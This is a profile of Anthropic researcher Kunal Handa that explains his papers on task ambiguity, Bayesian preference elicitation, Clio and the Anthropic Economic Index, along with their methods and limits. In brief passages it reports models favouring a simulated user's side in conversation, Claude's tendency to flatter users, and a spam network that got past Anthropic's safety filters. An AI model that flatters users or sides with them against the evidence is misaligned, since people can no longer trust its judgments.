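# Kunal Handa: from language model research to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

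## Who is Kunal Handa, and how did he come to Anthropic?

Kunal Handa is a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic who studies how people use AI language models in their work and education. He is joint first author of the 2025 paper behind the Anthropic Economic Index, a continuing series of reports on the work tasks people use the company's AI for. He also led Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI model interviews people for research. On his web page, Handa describes his focus as "improving the societal impact of AI systems".

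A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which is enough for it to answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Anthropic calls both its language models and the assistant that runs on them Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they were concerned that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, according to *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile in The Verge of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which Handa joined. The team studies "how AI affects people, both individually and collectively", according to its web page, *Societal Impacts*.

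### Brown, Stanford and Oxford

Handa studied linguistics and computer science as an undergraduate at Brown University, where he did research with Ellie Pavlick and Chen Sun. He also taught. Brown's computer science department had a program that relied on undergraduate teaching assistants to bring ethical questions into its technical courses. Thousands of students in fourteen courses had taken part by December 2020, according to Brown CS (2020), and the department's chair, Ugur Çetintemel, hoped that "the line between ethical content and technical content will eventually disappear".

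Handa held one of these posts, for the course on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models. He wrote teaching material on the harm that deep learning could do to society, and ran exercises on ethical frameworks, the cyclical nature of bias in language models, and the case for and against regulating advances in the field. In his last year he founded and led a reading group on explainable AI, the study of why a model produces the output it does. The group also covered other topics, including computer vision and systems of several interacting agents. In 2022 he wrote an article for the department's annual magazine about what happens to voters' data in elections. According to his page, he has also tutored current and former prisoners for a high-school equivalency exam.

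He spent two summers at Stanford University, advised by Noah Goodman, Diyi Yang and Dora Demszky. He worked with Goodman in the Computation and Cognition Lab on how people and language models handle unclear instructions. He worked with Demszky in the Stanford group for natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) on uses of language models in teaching. His page does not date the summers, but the paper with Goodman appeared in December 2022 and one with Demszky and Yang in 2023.

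In 2023 he began an MSc by Research, a research-based master's degree, at the University of Oxford. Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar supervised him in the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), according to his OATML profile, *Kunal Handa*. The profile lists his interest as deploying large AI models safely in the real world, starting from human cognition and values.

How and when this period ended is less clear. OATML's *Group Members* page lists Handa among its former members, with the years 2023 to 2025, and he writes on his own page only that he "was an MSc by Research student". Neither page shows whether Oxford awarded the degree, and Handa does not give a date for his start at Anthropic.

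His papers somewhat narrow down when he joined Anthropic. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, October 2024), on training models to abstain from questions they cannot answer, still lists him under Oxford. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) lists him as third author, under Anthropic. It describes Anthropic's tool for summarising patterns across many conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy. Authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work, and a project on Clio's scale takes more than a few weeks, so he may well have been at Anthropic before the October paper came out. If so, he was probably still enrolled at Oxford at the time.

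### The email to Alex Tamkin

Handa's connection to Anthropic was Alex Tamkin, a researcher whose PhD advisor at Stanford, Noah Goodman, also advised Handa. On his website, Tamkin lists projects he started or helped lead, including Clio, the Economic Index, and Artifacts, an interface for collaborating with Claude. By the time Field's profile came out in December 2025, Tamkin had moved to Anthropic's alignment team, which works to understand the company's models and make them safer.

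According to Field, Handa joined after sending Tamkin a cold email. Handa was then a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts, and he had noticed that Tamkin was trying to answer similar questions about computers at Anthropic.

The dates do not quite fit this story. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), a December 2022 paper on unclear instructions, already listed Tamkin and Handa as joint first authors. All four authors, including Goodman, gave Stanford as their institution, and Handa did not start at Oxford until the following year. Tamkin cannot have been on the Societal Impacts team before 2023, because by Field's account the team had only one member until February of that year. So if Handa wrote to Tamkin there as a graduate student, the two had already published together.

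The mention of babies is also puzzling. Handa did work on small children's language: *Peekbank* (Zettersten, Yurovsky and colleagues, 2022), which he wrote with 21 others, describes a database of eye-tracking experiments on how infants and toddlers recognise words. But the journal accepted that paper in May 2022, and it lists Handa's affiliation as Brown. The papers that list him at Oxford are about language models.

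The accounts could be reconciled in several ways. The email could date from before the Stanford paper, when Handa was an undergraduate and Tamkin a doctoral student, and the retelling could have mistakenly used their later positions. Handa could also have written twice, the second time about a job, or had a project on infants at Oxford that never led to a publication. Neither Field nor Handa's page confirms any of these explanations.

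Handa and Tamkin were certainly working together before Handa moved to Anthropic. In March 2024, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) described how an AI system can choose questions that reveal what a person wants. Handa, then at Oxford, was the first author. Tamkin, by then at Anthropic, and Belinda Li of MIT jointly advised the work and shared last authorship. However they first made contact, Tamkin had by then seen Handa's work closely for more than a year.

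### MIT or Anthropic

Deep Ganguli, who started and leads the Societal Impacts team, talked Handa into taking the job. Ganguli has a PhD in computational neuroscience from New York University and was the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He was there in May 2020 when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model far more capable than he had thought possible, and Field reports that he decided he could not just watch. His friend Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, then recruited him to Anthropic. Ganguli, Clark and Tamkin had also written a paper together in 2021 about the social effects of large language models, so Handa was joining a small circle.

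Ganguli told Field that he was recruiting Handa and Saffron Huang, who were both choosing between his team and graduate school at MIT. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*, Huang had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tries to give the public a say in how AI develops, and had worked at DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute. She already knew the team from a joint project in 2023, in which about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans helped write rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Two of Handa's co-authors on the March 2024 paper were at MIT.

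Ganguli began his pitch by asking what they wanted to accomplish during a PhD. By his account, they named things his team was already working on. He told them they could do all of it at Anthropic alongside engineers, designers and product managers, whereas in academia "you'll kind of be lone wolf-ing it". He prefers what he calls "team science", in which people with different training work on one problem. In his experience, universities tend to have people with the same training working on many different problems, and he had found that hard to change at Stanford.

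This account comes from the recruiter, who has reason to promote the team, but it matches how Anthropic has advertised such jobs. In an undated posting, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, the company sought someone to devise new ways of measuring AI systems for traits that matter to society or policy, build the tools to do it, and explain the results to people outside the team. Handa was a close fit, with a degree in linguistics and computer science, two published experiments comparing or pairing language models with human participants, and a record of teaching about AI's harms.

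### The team he joined

The Societal Impacts team began with Ganguli alone, when Anthropic was a research lab with no products. Esin Durmus, a researcher interested in language and persuasion, joined in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. Tamkin followed, and Huang remembers the team having three people when she worked on her 2023 project. By December 2025 the team had nine people, in a company of more than 2,000. It had published research on AI's economic effects, persuasiveness, use around elections and potential for discrimination. Field found no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors, whose safety teams mostly deal with more immediate harms such as scams and bioweapons.

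Until Claude launched, the team tested unreleased models and tried to guess how people would use them. Soon after the launch, millions of people were using Claude, and the team had no good way to see what for. Miles McCain, a research engineer on the team, built Clio to find out. As an undergraduate, McCain had done privacy engineering for Apple, helped protect elections at the US government's cybersecurity agency, and worked on online safety at the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to Stanford's *Miles McCain*. At Anthropic, he also studies how people turn to Claude for emotional support and how to limit its tendency to flatter users.

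Executives seldom assign the team projects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying the economic impact of AI, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. The Economic Index came out of that. The episode probably reflects both the team's freedom and its distance from executives. Ganguli does not speak to Amodei regularly, and most of the team told Field that they wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its own products. They also had more ideas than time. Anthropic has since announced that the team is part of a larger body, the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark.

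### Freedom to publish

Handa and Huang hesitated over Ganguli's offer, he says, mainly because a university might leave them freer to publish findings that make AI companies look bad. The worry was reasonable, since Ganguli works for a tech company and describes his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that such companies have an incentive to keep quiet.

He replied that the team had so far been able to publish such findings, even when they revealed things Anthropic needed to fix. He told Field that in four years he had never felt a lack of support from the leadership. The Clio research is the best evidence for his account. With Clio, McCain and Tamkin found a network of automated accounts that Anthropic's safety filters had missed, which was using the free version of Claude to generate spam for search engines. They also found people using Claude to write pornographic stories. The team published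 all this, and McCain said he was "pretty surprised" at how open the company let them be about the gaps in its systems.

But the spam network is a fairly easy case. Anthropic was able to ban the accounts, and disclosing the episode made the company look careful. A finding that Claude harms its paying customers, or one that angers the government, would be a harder test, and neither Ganguli nor his colleagues gave Field an example of that kind. Ganguli's answer also describes what has happened so far, and doesn't bind Anthropic in future.

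Field notes that the team's work needs Anthropic's approval, a sharp contrast with the universities and nonprofits most of its members came from. The company was also cautious during her visit. Public relations staff stayed with her throughout and turned down her request to see the team's desks, or even a photograph of them with the screens blacked out. She doubts that the team's current freedom will last, because so much money is at stake and the company's relations with the Trump administration had become delicate by late 2025. The Verge called its follow-up interview with her *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*.

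Access to data is an argument for Ganguli's side that does not depend on trusting Anthropic's goodwill. He values his access to usage records that he could not study from outside. Tamkin and colleagues explain in the Clio paper that AI companies have competitive reasons to keep such records to themselves, even where publishing them would serve the public. Academics can use public collections of chatbot conversations, but these give a different picture. One collection, WildChat, contains many requests for help writing prompts for image generators, and another has many conversations in which people were just testing what the model could do. At MIT, Handa would not have needed anyone's permission to publish, but he would have had no direct access to the Claude conversations on which his best-known work is based.

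## What did he study before Anthropic?

Two of Handa's papers from before Anthropic address the same problem, that people rarely tell an AI system everything it needs to know. He helped measure how well language models guess what people mean, and then led the design of a system that asks them directly. He also published on teaching, on how infants recognise words, and on what models represent internally. The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and have long since been overtaken, so the scores below don't reflect how current models perform.

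### Guessing what a person means

Task ambiguity arises when instructions and examples fit more than one possible task. It differs from ambiguity in a sentence. Someone asked whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" knows what the task is, and only the sentence is unclear.

Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a test of task ambiguity, and presented it in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They released the code through Handa's account on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

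Each AmbiBench sentence has two features that could decide whether its label is X or Y, and the person or model has to work out which feature counts. Here is one item:

| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon. | animal | outdoors | X |
| The director is in the museum. | human | indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow. | human | outdoors | ? |

After the first two sentences, X could mean "animal" or "outdoors". The hiker is a human outdoors, so the label is Y if it depends on the subject and X if it depends on the place, as it did in this item. A clear instruction, such as to write X for any outdoor location, shows which meaning is intended. In the unclear version, the researchers replaced the category with the words "category withheld". Other sentences paired a religious or secular leader with "he" or "she", or a proper noun with a negation.

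In the first experiment, each model got 720 such prompts with each kind of instruction. The researchers also hired 84 people online and showed each a single prompt, so that nobody could improve with practice. With the unclear instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, except that people were always right on negation, perhaps because a "not" stands out to human readers. With the clear instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six features, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close to them. All the other models did poorly. The human scores come from small groups, with only 33 people seeing the clear instruction, or five or six per feature.

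The second experiment used only the unclear instruction, but gave up to twenty examples, showing the right answer after each guess. This time text-davinci-002 clearly beat the 96 human participants. Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling this superhuman, since people may tire or lose concentration over twenty near-identical sentences. Every model also fell well short of an ideal learner, for which five examples are enough about 94% of the time, because each labelled sentence after the first has an even chance of ruling out one of the two features.

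The models differed in size and in whether OpenAI had trained them further on human feedback, meaning people's demonstrations and ratings of good answers. Neither greater size nor feedback training was enough alone. Without feedback training, davinci, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), did worse than curie, a model about 26 times smaller. Feedback training made curie worse and davinci much better. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its feedback-trained models, which may also have differed from the plain versions in other ways.

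OpenAI described the feedback training as teaching models to follow instructions, so it was surprising that the models also coped well with unclear ones. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of the training examples had been ambiguous. To test this, they trained the plain davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four of the six features, then tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002, and beat it over the first eight examples. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. This is good evidence that training on ambiguous prompts can teach the skill, but confirming whether OpenAI's own models learned it that way would require its unreleased training data.

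AmbiBench is very artificial, with only two possible tasks at a time, so the team also tried something closer to office work. They showed text-davinci-002 two requests to create storage space on Amazon's cloud service, both for people with Japanese names and both using a data centre in Japan. When the next request was for someone with a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes changed the location, and it did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin nearly eliminated the problem, but a user would first have to notice it in a long line of code.

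### Do models ask when they are unsure?

A model taking AmbiBench could only guess what was meant, but in ordinary use it could also ask the person. Later researchers have studied whether models do this. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role different actresses have had in different films. Most models correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always answered when simply given the question. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

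The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. The prompts called for an answer, which discourages asking for clarification. Many of the models also flagged clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60 to 80% overstates how well they detected ambiguity. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by 2026.

Newer models can ask useful questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 100 programming jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The first request always left out important details. The model had to question a simulated client before writing any code, and could not ask more afterwards. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted and delivering working software for 67% of the jobs.

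Models that understood the client better tended to deliver more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. With only nine models, this may just mean that stronger models are better at both. Li and colleagues also instructed every model to seek clarification, so their results don't show how often current models would do so unprompted.

### Choosing the best question

Handa's 2024 paper is about which questions to ask. It builds on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Belinda Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Jacob Andreas, who all worked on Handa's paper too. In the earlier work, they prompted a language model to question a user and then predict the user's choices. This works with almost any subject, but gives little control over what the model asks. Since the 1950s, statisticians have had a method called Bayesian optimal experimental design for choosing informative questions.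 It normally requires someone to specify in advance which features matter, which is hard for something like a person's taste in news.

Handa and colleagues combined the two in a system called OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), and tested it on recommending news articles. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten topics that might matter to a reader, such as politics, food or sport, and ranks them by likely importance.
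2. OPEN sets up a probability distribution over how strongly the reader likes or dislikes each topic. Each weight starts centred on zero, with a wider spread for the topics that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. OPEN considers questions that offer a choice between two articles, each combining two topics, and picks the most informative one. Ten topics allow 45 such articles, and so 990 different pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into a plain question and makes up an example article for each side.
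5. The reader picks one, and OPEN updates the distribution.
6. To predict the reader's choice between two real articles, GPT-4 rates both on the ten topics, and OPEN applies the weights it has learned.

An exact update would take too much computation, so OPEN uses a sample of "personas", each a full set of weights the reader might have. After each answer, it counts personas more heavily if they match it, fits a bell curve to the result and draws new personas from that curve.

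The choice of question in step 3 depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible preferences θ have probabilities p, their entropy is H(θ) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A good question is one whose answer should reduce the entropy a lot. Since OPEN has to choose before it knows the answer, it averages over the possible answers y to a question q, according to how likely each one is. This gives the expected information gain:

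EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) × H(θ | q, y)

OPEN also calculates how likely a given persona is to choose each of two articles. It adds up the persona's weights for the topics in each article, then subtracts the second total from the first to get d. The persona chooses the first article with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each article has one topic and there are only two personas, both equally likely. The food lover gives food a weight of 2 and everything else 0, and the politics fan does the same for politics. The entropy is then 1 bit.

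| Question | Food lover picks the first | Politics fan picks the first | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food or politics? | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Food or sport? | 88% | 50% | 0.13 bits |
| Sport or travel? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

OPEN would ask the reader to choose between food and politics. If the reader chose food, the probability that they are a food lover would rise from 50% to 88%, and the entropy would fall to 0.53 bits. Asking the same question again would gain only 0.21 bits on average, so with a more realistic ten topics, OPEN would probably ask about another topic instead.

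### Did OPEN work?

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on paid participants in the United States, with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from The New York Times. Some answered OPEN's questions, while others answered open-ended or either-or questions that GPT-4 wrote by itself. A further group had to interpret OPEN's chosen comparisons themselves, using raw lists of numbers and a key to the topics. The researchers then predicted participants' choices with OPEN's weights or by giving GPT-4 the conversation, depending on the condition.

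OPEN's questions combined with its own predictions did best. Its questions beat GPT-4's either-or questions when both used the same predictor, and its weights beat GPT-4's predictions when both used the same questions. People who had to decode the raw numbers did much worse, and one said they were "thoroughly confused". This raw-number format was meant to represent the older statistical methods, but it represents them poorly, since anyone using those methods in practice would have written the questions out in words.

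When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than both kinds of either-or question, including OPEN's. OPEN did best overall because its predictions were better, and it could not use free-text answers at all. The study is therefore stronger evidence for keeping explicit track of a person's preferences than for asking OPEN's kind of question. The open-ended questions annoyed some people. One complained that the chatbot kept asking the same thing, and another felt "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

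The scoring may also have favoured OPEN. The researchers measured how much accuracy improved from its level before the first answer, and gave more credit for early improvement. OPEN starts with no information about what the reader likes, so its first predictions are close to random. GPT-4 can base its first predictions on what most people probably like to read, which may leave it less room to improve.

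The team also asked people to rank the ten topics, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. The weights OPEN had learned did better, probably because a ranking doesn't show how much more someone likes one topic than the next. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one subject, one commercial model, a fixed list of topics and either-or questions.

Other researchers have since used similar ideas. *BED-LLM* (2025) also chooses questions by expected information gain, but represents a person's film taste as a paragraph of text instead of ten weights. With 200 simulated users, it led to better-rated film recommendations than simply prompting a model to ask questions. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several weighted descriptions of what a user may want and adjusts the weights after each choice, much as OPEN does with its personas. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation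 of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts expected information gain for the chance that people won't answer, which matters more outside a paid study.

Newer models still don't always update their beliefs well unaided. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with publicly available weights on several tasks, including working out what type of viewer someone is from their film ratings. Larger models sometimes drew overly strong conclusions from a series of coin tosses, and models favoured a simulated user's side more when they talked with that user than when they only read the same evidence. Training may help. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares models with an ideal assistant that learns from a user's flight choices how much they care about price, duration, stops and departure time.

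### Teaching and other research

Handa also led a study of language models in education. Many teachers want to encourage a growth mindset, the belief that people can improve their abilities over time, but find it hard. In *Mistakes Help Us Grow*, Handa, Clapper and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could help by rewording what teachers say. Two experienced teachers found 100 unsupportive remarks in transcripts of primary school maths lessons and rewrote them using a guide developed with the researchers. GPT-4 rewrote the same remarks using the same guide. Where a teacher had told a pupil to erase everything, GPT-4 thanked the pupil for trying and suggested looking at the problem together. The researchers then showed excerpts to 174 teachers and 1,006 students aged 13 to 15, and told them only afterwards that AI had edited some of them. After adjustment for the students' backgrounds and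 existing beliefs, 20% of students said they would choose a hard extra-credit assignment over an easy one from the teacher who made the original remark. This rose to 30% for the expert teachers' version and 37% for GPT-4's version after the researchers asked it to improve its first attempt. The students were reacting to a few lines of text about an imaginary class, so the results don't show that they would learn more. GPT-4 also used more formal language than the teachers, and the team advised against using it with students unless a teacher could adapt its wording.

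Handa had a smaller part in three other papers. The Peekbank paper lists most of its 22 authors in reverse alphabetical order, so his position in the list doesn't show how much he contributed. Zettersten and colleagues combined 20 datasets from 1,594 children, who heard a word such as "dog" while looking at two pictures, only one of which matched it. The database has kept growing, and *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* used 26 datasets from more than 2,500 children. Handa's web page also lists an undated essay about the semantics of the phrase "give a shit".

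Handa was third of seven authors on *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The paper tests whether a model that learns to predict an agent's moves in a simple grid world also keeps track of that world. The model received the starting layout, an instruction and the moves so far, but not where the moves had led. The researchers could still read the agent's position from the model's internal activity with 99.5% accuracy, against about 10% for an untrained model.

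He was the fourth of five authors on the abstention paper. Tjandra and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3 8B, answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the meanings varied a lot, they trained the model to say that it didn't know. "Paris is France's capital" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer, whereas an earlier method treated the difference in wording as a sign of doubt. The new method reduced false answers by up to 30.1% compared with earlier methods when the model replied in full sentences, and by up to 8.7% when it replied in a few words. It also needed no answer key, since it used the model's inconsistency to identify questions to decline.

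## What did he do on the Economic Index, and what did it find?

The Economic Index grew out of Clio. Handa was one of several people who ran experiments with Clio, and he then led the experiments for the first Index paper.

### Clio

Anthropic's staff could not read millions of conversations, and users often share private matters in them. With Clio, Claude does the reading and analysts see only descriptions of large groups. If a tenant asks for help with a letter to a named landlord, for example, an analyst should see no more than a group about rent disputes. Tamkin and colleagues describe the process:

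1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. An ordinary program adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
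4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on conversations about harmful topics. Claude had also written the artificial conversations, which may have made them easier to sort than real ones. But staff also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

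These privacy protections apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it skips steps 3 and 5, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Tamkin proposed Clio and led the project, while McCain built the full-scale system and ran most of the experiments. Handa ran the experiments on what people mainly use Claude for, and contributed to the writing and to the experiments on safety and on different languages. In a random sample of a million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6 to 10%. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elder care. The safety experiments found missed abuse and also false alarms, such as Anthropic's filters flagging the combat statistics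 of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful.

### Who did what on the Index paper

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Clio to study how people use AI for work. Handa and Tamkin were joint first authors. According to the contribution statement, Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods and analysis. Handa led "experimentation and implementation" and made core contributions to the methods and analysis. Handa and McCain developed the system for matching conversations to tasks, and McCain built the technical infrastructure. Huang and Durmus gave feedback and helped check the results, and Ganguli guided the project throughout.

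Amodei is also an author. He is credited with guidance and discussion but not with the idea, which fits Ganguli's account of his message to the team. Handa deserves much of the credit for producing the first results, but less for the concept.

### Matching conversations to work

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a new technology may take over only some of them. Earlier researchers had used this approach to predict which tasks AI could do. Handa and colleagues instead counted the tasks people were already using Claude for. They took their list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks and skills each involves.

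O*NET's 19,530 tasks were too many to fit in a single prompt, so the team had Claude arrange them in a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the tasks themselves at the bottom. Claude could then start at the top and choose the best match at each level.

Suppose a florist asks Claude to fix the script that calculates delivery charges on her website, then returns with a new error message after trying the corrected version. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first checks whether the conversation could involve an occupational task. It could, so Claude sorts it through a hierarchy of tasks, from information technology to software and website development to the O*NET task of modifying software to correct errors. That task appears in the results only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts match it. The florist's conversation counts toward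 the total for programmers rather than florists. If O*NET lists the task under four occupations, each receives a quarter of the conversation.

Claude also labelled how each user worked with it, choosing from five patterns or "none":

| Pattern | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over the whole task | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user mainly reports results, such as error messages | Automation |
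| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user wants an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check their own work | Augmentation |

Automation here means Claude does the task with little human involvement, and augmentation means it works on the task with the user. The florist's conversation is a feedback loop, which counts as automation, because she only passes errors back to Claude. If she had asked for changes to how the charges work, it would probably have been task iteration, a form of augmentation.

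The boundary between automation and augmentation is thin, and Anthropic doesn't always draw it in the same place. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual, which looks like task iteration under the 2025 definitions. "Learning" also fits awkwardly under augmentation, since someone who asks how neural networks work may not be doing a job at all.

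### What the paper found

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations, although they employ only about 4% of US workers. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came second with 10.3%, probably because many conversations involved writing and marketing. Physical work such as farming and transport hardly appeared. Use was highest for occupations in the top quarter of wages, especially programming. It was low for waiters and for some of the very best-paid occupations, such as anaesthetists.

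People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, at least half in 11%, and at least three quarters in only 4%. Physical therapists were at the one-quarter mark, with people using Claude for the job's research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment. Handa and colleagues concluded that people were using AI for parts of jobs and seldom for whole ones. They classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation.

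For the 36% figure, a task counts if it appears in at least 15 of a million sampled conversations, and those 15 could all come from five people. The figure therefore doesn't show that a third of workers use Claude, or that Claude does a quarter of anyone's job. It also depends on how much data the researchers collect, because rarer tasks pass the threshold in a larger sample. By January 2026 it had reached 49%, but that number combines the samples from every edition, so it would probably have risen even if people's habits had stayed the same.

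Handa and colleagues also compared their results with a 2023 forecast by Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of US workers. In the Claude data, 57% of occupations had reached that level. The comparison is loose because the forecast is a share of workers, while the Claude figure is a share of occupations, each counted equally regardless of size.

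### How accurate were the labels?

The team checked 150 conversations by hand for each kind of label. Under Anthropic's privacy rules, they could read only conversations on which users had sent feedback, and these may not be typical. They judged the choice of task acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom. They judged the collaboration pattern to be the best available label in 90.7% of cases.

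Although these scores are good for such a crude classification, a 9% error rate matters when the split is as close as 57 to 43. Errors in both directions would largely cancel out, but if Claude tended to mistake automation for augmentation, or the reverse, the true split could be several points different.

In a second, tougher check, the team used Clio to group about 2.8 million conversations and then matched whole groups to O*NET tasks. The results agreed closely with the original method for broad occupational categories, where the correlation was at least 0.95. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The Index is therefore much more trustworthy for broad categories such as "computer and mathematical occupations" than for any one task.

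Handa and colleagues blamed this partly on O*NET, which has many near-duplicate tasks, such as troubleshooting network problems and finding the source of a breakdown. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) note that many O*NET tasks also combine several activities, so it is often hard to tell which one is relevant. They split the tasks into about 16,000 simpler activities. That might help with the compound tasks, but a longer list of similar activities could also make Claude more likely to choose the wrong one.

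### What the numbers can bear

The paper covers only the free and Pro versions of Claude's chat website and excludes business customers. In September 2025, Anthropic published the first figures for its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Automation made up 77% of business use there, compared with about half of use on the website. The paper's 57% figure for augmentation therefore applies to people chatting with Claude and is weak evidence about AI at work in general.

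The main sample also covered an unusual period, 16 to 23 December 2024, when many students and office workers were about to start their holidays. In later data, usage varied with the calendar. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to the June 2026 edition. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic (2026) attributed partly to winter breaks.

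The Index records what work people bring to Claude, but it is a poor guide to who those people are. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that a question about nutrition may come from someone planning dinner rather than a dietitian. They found that 23% of the conversations that passed their screening were unrelated to work, but the other 77% included some that were only "possibly" work. When Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) classified all conversations by purpose in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, only 46% were for work. People also use Claude at work for tasks outside their own occupation. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

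The researchers also couldn't see what people did with Claude's answers. If someone had Claude write a whole report and then rewrote it themselves, the conversation would still count as automation. Handa and colleagues therefore suggested that the true share of augmentation might be higher than 57%. It could also be lower, for instance if people ask Claude for an explanation and then have another tool do the job.

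A Stanford team that included Diyi Yang, one of Handa's former advisers, has since tried a different measure. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed questions for Clio, and the Societal Impacts team ran them on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. On a five-point scale of human control, people led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%, far below the Index's figures for automation.

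Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The Index measures how much back-and-forth there is, while Shao and colleagues measure who is in charge, so a user who gives one precise order could count as automating in the Index and leading in their study. Shao and colleagues also tested each question on only ten public conversations, and rewrote the instructions until Claude's answers on those same ten matched their own. The study is a good reason not to treat 43% as the share of work people have handed over to AI, but it doesn't establish that 18% is the right number.

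Neither study can show what happens to jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews about this at 58 companies that use Claude. People described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which labeling conversations could not have revealed. The companies were all Anthropic customers, so they can't represent employers in general.

### How the Index has changed

The split between automation and augmentation has moved back and forth since the first paper. These are the figures for Claude's chat website:

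| Sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | about 44% |

The first row differs slightly from the original 57 and 43, probably because the later editions' totals include conversations that fit neither group. The augmentation figure for February 2026 comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site. The automation figure beside it is an estimate that assumes about 3% of conversations still fitted neither group, as in November.

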